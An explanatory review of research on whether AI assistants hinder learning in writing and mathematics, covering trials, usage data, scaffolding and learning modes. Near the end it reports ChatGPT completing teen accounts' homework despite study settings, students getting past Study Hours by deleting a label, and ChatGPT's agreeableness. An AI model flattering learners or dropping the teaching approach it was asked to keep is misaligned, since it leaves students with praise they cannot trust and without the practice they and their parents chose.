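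An experiment by Lira and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, comes closer to testing writing skill. AI help raised people's scores on a cover-letter writing test a day later by 0.41 standard deviations. A good cover letter is short and follows a standard pattern, so people can learn a lot from seeing one. But an argument about banning cars has no standard pattern to copy, and a polished example may teach less about how its author decided what to say.

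Dai (2026), in *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, found that training can help undergraduates keep what they gain from AI feedback. Over six weeks, 120 students of English received AI feedback on two essays, then wrote a final one without it. Some had learned a procedure for judging the AI's suggestions, some had practised comparing their own ratings of their work with its actual quality, and some had done both. Students with both kinds of training maintained the quality of their writing best on the final essay. Every group used AI, so the study can't show whether these students would have done as well with ordinary teaching.

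### Trials with school-age writers

Few trials measure how well school pupils later write without help. Most test feedback on a draft and then mark the revised version. In a 2024 study by Jennifer Meyer, described in West Side Spirit's *Can AI Really Help You Become a Better Writer?*, 200 German high-school students received AI feedback on an essay in English. Their revised essays were better than those of 250 students who revised without it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a randomised trial in middle school in which AI feedback improved pupils' revisions and motivation compared with no feedback.

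A better revision may show only that a pupil followed instructions. If an assistant points out that a paragraph has no example and she adds one, she may still forget to include one in the next essay she writes without help.

The largest trial measured results with a test that students took without AI, Brazil's national college entrance exam. J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, describes the trial in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*. Lycia Lima and Flávio Riva studied about 19,000 students in the last years of high school at 178 public schools. Some schools received software that gave feedback on practice essays for the exam, and human graders checked its output. Students who used the software wrote more practice essays and scored higher on the exam, and J-PAL reports that public-school students closed 9% of the gap with private schools.

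This is good evidence that automated feedback can help older adolescents write better on their own. But the project ran from 2018 to 2020, before ChatGPT, and the software commented on essays that students had written. The software probably helped partly because it gave students a reason to write more, whereas a general-purpose assistant can write the essays for them.

Xiao and Sun followed 69 Chinese students for 35 school weeks, from the spring of 11th grade to the spring of 12th (roughly ages 16 to 18). The students did ten exercises in English. In each, they had 40 minutes to read the start of a story and continue it in about 150 words. All of them then received an AI-generated score, model answers and comments from their teacher, and 33 also received detailed AI feedback on their errors and style. Because the feedback came after each exercise, their work on the next one gave some idea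 of what they had learned.

The scores of students who received extra feedback fell at first and later rose faster. Of ten types of error, only using the wrong part of speech ("he ran quick" for "he ran quickly") became reliably less common. The students had chosen whether to receive the extra feedback, so the keener ones may have signed up. Even if the feedback caused the improvement, it mainly concerned grammar, and writing a better argument takes more than grammar.

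Other studies of second-language writing are smaller. In *AI-Assisted Writing Feedback for Enhancing Secondary Students’ Writing Skills*, 60 Turkish high-school students wrote essays over eight weeks, and those who received AI feedback improved more on a writing test than those who received a teacher's feedback. *Human vs. Machine Feedback* (Gok Acan and Liman Kaban, 2026) compared ChatGPT's feedback with a teacher's among 53 fifth-graders (usually aged 10 or 11) in Istanbul, but it compared whole classes and measured revisions. *The Impact of ChatGPT as a Formative Feedback Tool* (Farhane) studied 87 Moroccan secondary students for eight weeks without assigning them at random. With so few classes, a better teacher or a livelier group could make either kind of feedback look more effective.

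Studies of pupils writing in their first language are no more conclusive. In a randomised trial in grades 8 to 11 (roughly ages 13 to 17), pupils who used an automated feedback tool scored 0.25 of a standard deviation higher on an end-of-year writing task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newsela (2025), which published a summary of the trial, sells a later version of the tool. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), 143 American students in grades 7 to 11 who used an AI tool that commented on their drafts thought their writing improved as they revised. Their opinion is weak evidence, since the Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot misjudged what they had learned.

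These trials all tested feedback. None of them had one group of pupils hand in essays drafted by an assistant and another group write their own, then compared how well both wrote unaided a few months later. That experiment would come closest to answering the question about the 14-year-old. For now, the argument that outsourcing essays slows a young writer's progress is based on how writing develops and on the losses in mathematics.

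### One essay, three uses of an assistant

For her essay on banning cars, the girl could use an assistant to find ideas, write the draft or comment on a draft of her own. She would practice different skills in each case.

| Part of the work | Assistant finds ideas | Assistant writes the draft | Assistant gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | She chooses from a list | She thinks of them | She thinks of them |
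| Plan | She makes it | She makes it | She makes it |
| Sentences | She writes them | None | She writes them |
| Revision | She finds and fixes the problems | She checks someone else's text | She fixes problems the assistant found |

If she asks for ideas, she might get five reasons for a ban and five against. She still has to choose between them, which is useful practice if she compares them carefully. But she could just take the first three and write a paragraph on each, which would be knowledge telling with the assistant's knowledge instead of her own. The essay would look more mature than her usual work, although she would have written it the same way she did when she was ten.

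In the second case, she gives the assistant her claim and three reasons and asks for a 600-word essay. She has done some thinking and may feel that the essay is hers. But if she wrote the paragraph about shops herself, she would run into the problem of deliveries and have to change her claim. The assistant can deal with deliveries in one smooth sentence, and she may never notice the problem.

She gets the most practice if she writes first and then asks for the weakest point in her argument. The assistant might reply that her second reason, about fumes, repeats her first, about air quality. She then has to find a new reason or combine the two. She misses the chance to practice spotting the repetition herself, which she will need to do in an exam. A beginner may not have spotted it anyway, so this loss is probably small at first and grows as she improves.

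Students don't necessarily use AI assistants in the way that gives them the most practice. Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, analysed 564 messages that 97 university students sent to an AI assistant while writing an essay based on two texts. In 132 messages, the students asked it to write something, and in 40 they asked it to evaluate text they had pasted in. Those who sent more messages tended to write less of the essay themselves. The study did not measure what the students learned.

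Poquet and colleagues also separate messages in which the student directs the work, such as "Move last paragraph to the beginning", from those that leave it to the assistant, such as "Create an outline". The girl can switch from the first kind to the second just by typing "fix it".

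## Whether the effects differ between adolescents and adults

Most of the mathematics experiments tested schoolchildren, while most of the writing experiments tested undergraduates. None gave teenagers and adults the same task and the same AI assistant, then compared how well each group did without it. Adolescents probably lose more practice to AI than most working adults. But there is no good evidence that the same use of an assistant harms them more than it harms adults, or that they recover less well afterwards.

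### Who spends less time on practice

The best data on exposure come from ALEKS, a website for learning mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025, at levels from fifth grade (ages 10 to 11) to College Algebra.

The researchers could not see whether students used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Suppose word problems took ten minutes before ChatGPT and now take seven, while graph problems took eight minutes and still do. Time on word problems has then fallen by 30% relative to graph problems. If a faster website had cut both times by 30%, the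 relative change would be zero.

The table gives the relative change over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no detectable change) | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College Algebra | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

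Time spent on graph problems stayed stable at every level. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the true falls may be larger than the measured ones.

The 31% fall among high-school students could come from rushing on some problems rather than every student working a third less, because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight. If students finished one word problem in six in a tenth of the usual time and did the rest as before, the average would fall by nearly a third. Middle-school students would produce their result by rushing about one problem in 24 in the same way.

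To check whether students had simply become faster at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues examined 12.2 million answers to an ALEKS test that more than 400 American colleges use to place students in mathematics courses. Students' relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% when they took the test unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. This difference is hard to explain unless students were getting outside help.

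The placement test also gives some evidence about learning. The software picks most questions to suit the student, but about one in 30 is random. On these random questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly in supervised tests fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of answering correctly, that means a fall to about 53%. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

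In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain both this rise and the fall in supervised results. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence of why their supervised results fell. If students had become worse at reading, for example, they would have found word problems harder, and AI could have hidden this in unsupervised tests. The students who took the placement test were also a different group from those whose practice times the researchers measured.

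Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company. The study suggests that students can cheat on ALEKS's word problems, but that its interactive graph problems are harder to cheat on.

The table shows which students probably use AI, not how much it harms them. A fifth-grader who hardly uses AI can't have lost much, but she might lose more than a college student if she used it as often. The researchers measured retention only in students entering college, so they can't compare the harm at different ages or tell whether those students missed the practice at 15 or at 18.

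*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned.

Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that older students use AI more because they do more work alone, with less supervision. Supervision may matter more than age itself, and it may explain why the older students in the Chinese county, who were more closely supervised, lost less.

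The ALEKS records therefore support only part of the claim that adolescents are more exposed. High-school students changed their habits much more than younger pupils did, but the high-school and college figures are too close to tell apart. Many students taking College Algebra are probably 18 or 19, which still counts as adolescence here, and few 40-year-olds have mathematics homework. Teenagers seem more exposed than most adults because they are students, and a 22-year-old student may be just as exposed. The gap between middle and high school may also have narrowed, since RAND's survey found that middle-school pupils' use of AI for homework was still rising quickly in late 2025.

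### What happens when adults learn with AI

In several experiments, adults have also learned less when an assistant did some of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who regularly used Python. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

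The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026). They were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them.

Some people learned a lot with the assistant. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or careful programmers may have been the ones who asked only about concepts.

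Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls the participants "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and most were aged 25 to 35. They were new to Trio. Those who used AI did worse at every level of coding experience, though only four people had been coding for three years or less. General experience doesn't seem to have protected people who were learning something new.

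In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. The first two tested a familiar skill, solving problems with fractions, starting with simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some participants had an assistant that already had the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

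In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 73% for the others. Some of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three problems during practice, which removed people who were bad at fractions unless the assistant had solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before practice, and the gap was smaller, with assistant users solving 71% and the others 77%. The third experiment used reading questions instead of fractions, and assistant users answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

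People who had lost the assistant also gave up more often. They skipped 20% of the final problems in the first experiment, compared with 11% for the others, and 8% compared with 1% in the third. In the second experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels harder once people are used to instant answers. They add that people who get little chance to work alone may never find out what they can do.

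Some of the skipping has a simpler explanation. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist once the researchers took the assistant away. A 14-year-old whose exam counts towards her grade has more reason to try. The adults had also presumably learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with an assistant could hardly undo that. The fraction experiments mainly show that people do worse at a skill they already have when they haven't just practised it or don't want to make the effort. They do not show that people failed to acquire a skill.

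As with the programmers, the losses depended on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, people who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had done about equally well before practice, but they may have differed in how much they cared about doing well. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports a similar result from its logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they could no longer get it.

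Unlike either of these sets of experiments, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested what people remembered weeks later. Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil, aged 18 to 24, two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others were told to study without AI. About 45 days later, 85 of the 120 students took a surprise test under supervision. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the others.

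The students with ChatGPT studied for an average of 3.2 hours, and the others for 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Less time studying may therefore explain much of the loss, as it probably does for homework in China. Nobody tested the students straight after their presentations, so the experiment can't show whether the ChatGPT users forgot faster or had learned less to begin with.

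The test also covered all the topics, although each student had prepared a presentation on only one, so the scores may partly reflect what students learned from each other's presentations. Nobody monitored whether the comparison group avoided AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If some of Barcaui's students did the same, the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

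Other adults have done better after using AI. The Middlebury undergraduates knew more about their topic a week later. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that law students who used AI early in a project still benefited when they could no longer use it. AI may have given them better groundwork for that project without improving their legal skills.

### Comparing the losses at school and in adulthood

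The table sets the losses in these adult experiments beside the loss in the Turkish high school.

| Experiment | Who used AI | Test without AI | Loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students practising recent lessons | Straight afterwards, on very similar problems | About 0.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Adults practising fractions | Straight afterwards, on three problems | 0.19 |
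| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Adults answering reading questions | Straight afterwards, on three questions | 0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers learning a new library | Straight afterwards, on concepts and code | 0.74 |
| Barcaui | Undergraduates preparing a presentation | 45 days later, on a range of topics | 0.68 |

The last column of the table doesn't show that AI harms adults more than teenagers, because the studies differed in more than the participants' ages. The Turkish students had already had a lesson on each topic and could draw on what they had learned, while the programmers were seeing Trio for the first time. The Turkish students' chatbot was also wrong about half the time, whereas the assistant in the fraction experiments had the right answer to every problem.

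Standard deviations also depend on how much the people in a study differ from one another. A loss of five marks is 0.2 of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 25 marks, but 0.5 if it is ten. Percentages can also mislead. The reported loss was 17% in both the Turkish study and Shen and Tamkin's study, but this was only about five marks out of 100 for the Turkish students and about 17 for Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

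The two largest estimates are the least certain. The study of programmers included only 52 people, so the true loss could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. For Barcaui's students, the range is 0.24 to 1.12. The losses could therefore be similar at all these ages, or quite a bit larger in either the younger or the older groups.

The adult experiments make it less likely that the losses at school depend on something specific to the adolescent brain. Programmers around 30 learned less when an assistant took over part of their practice, and so did high-school students. We don't know whether the same amount of outsourcing reduces a 16-year-old's learning more than an adult's.

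### A survey that compared ages

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a widely reported study, surveyed 666 people and interviewed some of them in depth. According to Writing Partners, the participants lived in the United Kingdom and were grouped by age: 17 to 25, 26 to 45, and 46 and over. Younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower on critical thinking. IFLScience reports that people over 45 used AI least and scored higher.

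We would expect the youngest group to score lower on critical thinking if AI did more harm to the young, but also if it did no harm at all. Many people in that group had not finished their education, and Gerlich found that people with more education scored higher regardless of how much they used AI. The older group also had decades more experience of work, money and arguments. A survey in 2015 might have found the same gap, and without scores from before ChatGPT, nobody can tell how much of it is new.

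The scores are also hard to interpret because, as PsyPost explains, they combined tests of critical thinking with self-ratings. A 50-year-old may rate her own thinking more generously than a 19-year-old does, or may have had more chances to notice herself thinking critically.

Margondai and colleagues note that the link between using AI and thinking less critically was strongest among the youngest people in the survey. This finding bears more directly on whether the same use affects young people more. But a 19-year-old may use AI mostly for essays while a 50-year-old uses it for travel plans, so equal amounts of use could replace very different amounts of thinking. The youngest group was also aged 17 to 25, so the survey provides almost no evidence about 14-year-olds.

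### After people stop using AI

None of these studies followed people of different ages after they stopped using AI and gave them an equal chance to catch up. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani came closest, in a trial with chess club members.

*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how “Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders”* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a trial in which 216 players, about half of them aged 18 or younger, trained on a website for 12 weeks. All of them received automatic tips at important moments in their games, but some could also press a button for help whenever they wanted, and could see the best move.

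In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that chess players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Players with the button asked for help about five times a game at first and about 11 times by the end, although many knew that it was bad for their chess. The harm came from getting help with positions that were difficult but within their ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, which may partly explain why they improved less.

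According to Knowledge at Wharton, the gap was still there when the researchers tested the players again some weeks after the training ended. This doesn't show that the loss was permanent, or even hard to reverse, because the researchers did not give the players who had fallen behind extra training without the button. For the same reason, and because only a few weeks had passed, the result can't test the invented practice model's prediction that a beginner who stops outsourcing will nearly catch up after 50 weeks of ordinary practice.

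Barcaui's test after 45 days has the same limitation, since it measured what students remembered, not how quickly they could relearn it. There is little evidence about established skills either. The endoscopists who found fewer growths without AI are the best-known example of adults apparently losing a skill. Margondai and colleagues point out that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. The doctors also showed no significant decline on other measures, such as finding advanced growths. Even if they lost some skill, the study doesn't show how long they would take to regain it.

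### Adult beginners and adolescent beginners

The existing studies cover several combinations of age and prior skill, but with different tasks:

| | Learning something new | Already has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | Turkish students practising recent mathematics lessons | Younger members of the chess clubs |
| Adults | Programmers learning Trio | Americans doing fractions, and experienced endoscopists |

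The most important comparison is between the two groups in the middle column. If adolescent beginners lost more than adult beginners at the same task, after using the same assistant in the same way, that would be a reason to worry about age itself.

The chess trial gave younger and older players the same training, so it comes close to allowing a comparison by age, but Glessmer's account gives no results by age. It does report that more motivated players lost less and that skill made no such difference. All the players had at least a year of training, so the trial could not show what happens to complete beginners.

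Other evidence on prior skill is conflicting. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among people who had competed on teams in major student competitions. Skill might have protected them, but the competitions may also have selected people who kept thinking for themselves, since contestants have to program without AI. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises an experiment in which the students who initially knew least gained most from an AI tutor. Students who were better at managing their own work also gained more.

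That last result suggests why even adult and adolescent beginners would not be perfectly matched. A 40-year-old who has never written an argument has still spent decades meeting deadlines, spotting bad advice and finding out what she is good at. She might use an assistant more carefully than a 14-year-old for those reasons alone. To find out whether the same use affects the two groups differently, researchers would have to match them on starting skill and control how they use the assistant.

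## How an assistant could help a learner without doing the work

In two of the experiments with adults, people who chose to ask the assistant for hints or explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had worked alone. This fits much older research on how human tutors can help without taking over.

### Scaffolding

In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor helping 30 children aged 3 to 5 to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone. When a child got stuck, she gave a spoken hint first, and showed the child what to do only if the hint failed. Wood and colleagues called this help scaffolding. It lets learners do a task just beyond their ability, and the tutor withdraws it as they improve. The 3-year-olds mostly needed demonstrations and encouragement, the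 4-year-olds needed spoken corrections, and the 5-year-olds mainly wanted the tutor to confirm that they were right.

Later writers linked scaffolding to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help from an adult or a more capable classmate. Vygotsky gave the example of two children who can each solve problems at the level of a typical 8-year-old when working alone. With help, one can solve problems meant for 12-year-olds, and the other only those meant for 9-year-olds. A test taken alone would give both the same score, so a tutor has to find the zone by offering a little help and seeing what the child can do with it.

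### A procedure for giving hints

An AI assistant could follow the same approach in six steps. Suppose a student asks it to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5.

1. Find out the goal. If the equation is algebra homework, she needs to practise solving it.
2. Ask for an attempt. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9.
3. Diagnose the error. She multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4.
4. Give the least help that lets her continue.
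5. Check that she understands, for example by asking her to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 alone.
6. Give less help on the next problem.

The student's learning goal matters because a task usually includes some work that she doesn't need to practise. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) says that offloading can help when it frees a student's attention for what she is trying to learn. For example, if a student working on a physics problem already knows algebra, she could decide which equation applies and have the assistant solve it.

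For the fourth step, the assistant needs a range of hints, from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Level of help | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Prompt a check | Asks her to put x = 9 into both sides of the original equation, which gives 15 and 23 |
| Locate the mistake | Points to the line where she removed the brackets |
| Explain the idea | Explains that the 3 multiplies everything inside the brackets |
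| Do one step | Writes 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and leaves the rest to her |
| Give the solution | Shows every step to x = 17 |

In 1978, Wood and two colleagues tested a simple rule for tutors teaching young children to build a pyramid: give more help after a failure and less after a success. Afterwards, children whose tutor followed this rule were better at building the pyramid than children whose tutor only talked or only demonstrated.

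If the student can't find her mistake by checking x = 9, the assistant should point to the brackets. If that is enough, it can start by suggesting a check on the next problem and start with no hint on the one after that. It should give a stronger hint only after she has tried something, because otherwise she could get the whole solution by asking for help five times.

A worked example is better than a hint when the student doesn't know the method. If nobody has taught her to multiply out brackets, telling her to look at them again is useless, and a series of increasingly explicit hints amounts to a worked example in a confusing order. She probably needs an example if she can't make a first attempt, or if she repeats a mistake after the assistant has explained the idea. The assistant could solve a similar equation, such as 2(x − 5) = x + 1, and explain each step. It could then give her another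 with the last two steps left for her to fill in before she returns to her own. Once she can solve such equations, more examples would probably help her little, as the expertise reversal effect predicts.

### The same request from three people

Suppose three people each type "write my introduction". One is a 13-year-old who has to write an argumentative essay about banning cars and has never written one before. Another is 17 and revising for an English exam. The third is 40 and needs an introduction to a report for his manager.

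| | 13-year-old beginner | 17-year-old revising | 40-year-old at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Asks for her claim in one sentence, then shows her an introduction on another topic and explains what each sentence does | Asks her to write one in ten minutes and predict her mark | Writes it from his notes |
| After that | Comments on the biggest problem in her attempt and asks her to fix it | Asks her to compare her attempt with the marking criteria, then points out anything she missed | Lists the claims he should check before sending it |
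| Next time | Gives her an outline instead of an example | Gives no help until she has finished | Does the same, unless he wants to practise |

The three replies differ because the users have different goals and skills. If the 40-year-old were taking an evening writing class and had never written an argument, the assistant should give him much the same help as it gives the 13-year-old. If the 17-year-old were writing to her landlord about a broken boiler, the assistant could write the letter for her.

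An assistant can often find out a student's goal by asking. Northeastern University's *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025) instructs Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to tutor a student who wants to understand a concept or work through a problem, to help directly when she asks for something like flashcards or a summary, and to ask if it is unclear which she wants. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the assignment, because a teacher may set a summary so that students practise deciding what matters in a chapter.

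### Helping learners judge their own knowledge

A student can follow every hint correctly and still not know whether she could solve the next problem alone. An assistant could help by asking her to predict whether her answer is right before it tells her. It would have to show her the result, because predictions without feedback did not help in Ngai and Gilbert's memory experiment. After ten equations, it could point out that she was sure of nine answers but got six right.

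The assistant could also prompt her to check her work. If she puts x = 9 back into the equation, she can see for herself that something is wrong, and she can do the same in an exam. For an essay, she could cover her second paragraph and try to explain how it supports her claim.

An assistant that shows where it is uncertain would help a learner judge its answers. If she is writing about London's congestion charge, it could tell her that the starting date is well established but the effect on shops is disputed. This is useful only if the assistant doesn't attach the same warning to every answer.

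In Education International's *AI and cognitive offloading*, Leslie Loble suggests that the assistant pretend to be a confused beginner and have the student explain the topic to it. A student who couldn't explain why the 3 multiplies the 4 would soon find out. The assistant would need to make clear that it was pretending, or the student might take its mistakes for facts.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested feedback on how people were using an assistant. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 80, practised ten fraction problems and then answered six test questions without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance unless they explicitly asked for the full answer. After each problem, some people saw a short message about how much of the work they had handed over, what this meant for their practice and what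 to notice on the next problem. The message did not tell them to use the assistant less. Some people, including half of those who saw the messages, earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

| Group | Share of practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
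| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The points had no significant effect on either. Both intervals for feedback include 1, meaning no effect, and the results count as significant only because Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests.

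The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people who received feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't receive it.

People who received feedback did about as well on the test as those who had practised without an assistant. Feedback may therefore prevent a loss, but the experiment provides no evidence that it makes practising with AI better than practising alone. There was also little loss to prevent, since the assistant-only group did not do significantly worse than the group without an assistant. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever did.

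The study tested only adults, straight after practice. Their pay did not depend on their performance, so they were under less pressure to ask for full answers than a student with homework due.

### Learning modes and safety defaults

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced learning modes in 2025. ChatGPT's Study mode gives hints and asks questions, but at launch users could turn it off at any point in a conversation, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes Google's Guided Learning as a combination of open-ended questions, step-by-step explanations and quizzes. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* says Claude's learning mode guides students with questions and focuses on principles instead of solutions. Anthropic first offered it to universities, then to all users as an option in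 a menu of styles, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*.

These modes resemble scaffolding, but students have to choose them. OpenAI, the company most focused on teenagers, has made its safety rules the default and left most of its help with learning optional. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: put their safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat them like teenagers, and be transparent. None of the four is about schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* notes that OpenAI designed Study mode with college students in mind.

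In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that these users get the safety protections automatically but can choose whether to use Study mode, which the assistant suggests when a student seems to be taking a shortcut. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Study Hours", during which Study mode is on by default. In the announcement, OpenAI says its early evaluations of tools like this show "promising gains in student performance", but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether students kept those gains when they worked without ChatGPT.

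That month, Google (2026) made a Gemini tab available by default to students of all ages in Classroom, its software for schools, except where a school had already turned it off. Easier access doesn't ensure that the assistant teaches. When Common Sense Media (2026) assessed the school version of Gemini in January, students could leave Guided Learning whenever they wanted, and Gemini would complete homework and essays. It also treated a sixth-grader and a high-school senior the same, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

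The UK government asks for much more in *Generative AI* (2026), the Department for Education's guidance on product standards, which is mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. Many of its rules are about safety. Products should block harmful content, alert staff to signs of distress and avoid imitating a person. The guidance also treats flattery and unjustified confidence as forms of manipulation. This matters for learning too, because a student who is told that a weak paragraph is brilliant has no reason to fix it.

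Under a separate part of the standards, on "cognitive development", products should by default start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner for an attempt, and show a full solution only after a genuine one. They should also report to teachers how often students get the system to do their thinking.

| Source of the rule or mode | Who turns on the help with learning | How a student can get the full answer |
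|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Study mode | The student, or a schedule that she or a parent sets | Leave the mode or ask for the answer |
| Google's Guided Learning | The student | Switch to the ordinary assistant |
| Anthropic's learning mode | The user | Choose another style |
| UK product standards | The product, by default | Make a genuine attempt first |

The UK standards come closest to the hint procedure, but they may be too strict with beginners. Under them, products should not give complete worked examples by default, except in specific cases, such as reviewing what students already know. A student who has never seen anyone multiply out brackets is the most likely to need an example, and if the example uses a different equation, she still has to solve her own.

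The standards also count pasting text into an answer box as a sign of outsourcing. This would flag a student who pasted in an assistant's essay, but also one who wrote her own in a word processor. The standards don't define a "genuine" attempt either. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, researchers working with the department ask for examples of what the standards mean in practice. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools don't meet them. The standards are written for educational products, so they do little about the ordinary chatbot on a teenager's phone.

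### When the help doesn't work

Students can use hints to get the answer without working it out. Maier and colleagues cite research on older tutoring software in which learners who kept clicking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. Requiring an attempt between hints makes this harder, though a student can still type a random number.

Learners can also easily get current assistants to do the work for them. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests in which adults, using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, repeatedly asked ChatGPT to complete a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem and a history essay. With Study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of the 80 runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all of them. Before the teenage version launched, it had done so in about 80% of runs.

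Study Hours did not prevent this either. A student could delete the "@study" label from her message and get an ordinary reply. Even if she left it in, she often saw a box with the option "Show me the answer". The testers found no difference between the 13-year-old's and the 17-year-old's accounts, in schoolwork or anything else.

The tests show what a determined student can get, but they didn't measure how many students do this. ChatGPT usually taught the material if testers did not ask for the answer. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of tests, so the teenage version may not have caused the rise from 80% to 100%. But Study Hours adds only a label that a child can delete, and a parent who sets it could reasonably expect more than that.

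An assistant can also stop teaching even when no one pressures it to. In *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026), an 11th-grader named Annie says that ChatGPT sometimes seems to forget how she asked it to teach her as a conversation gets longer. *BAIC Weekly* (BAIC Center, 2026) argues that ChatGPT's agreeableness is a problem for children's learning and that Study mode doesn't fix it. Both accounts are informal, so they can't show how common the problem is.

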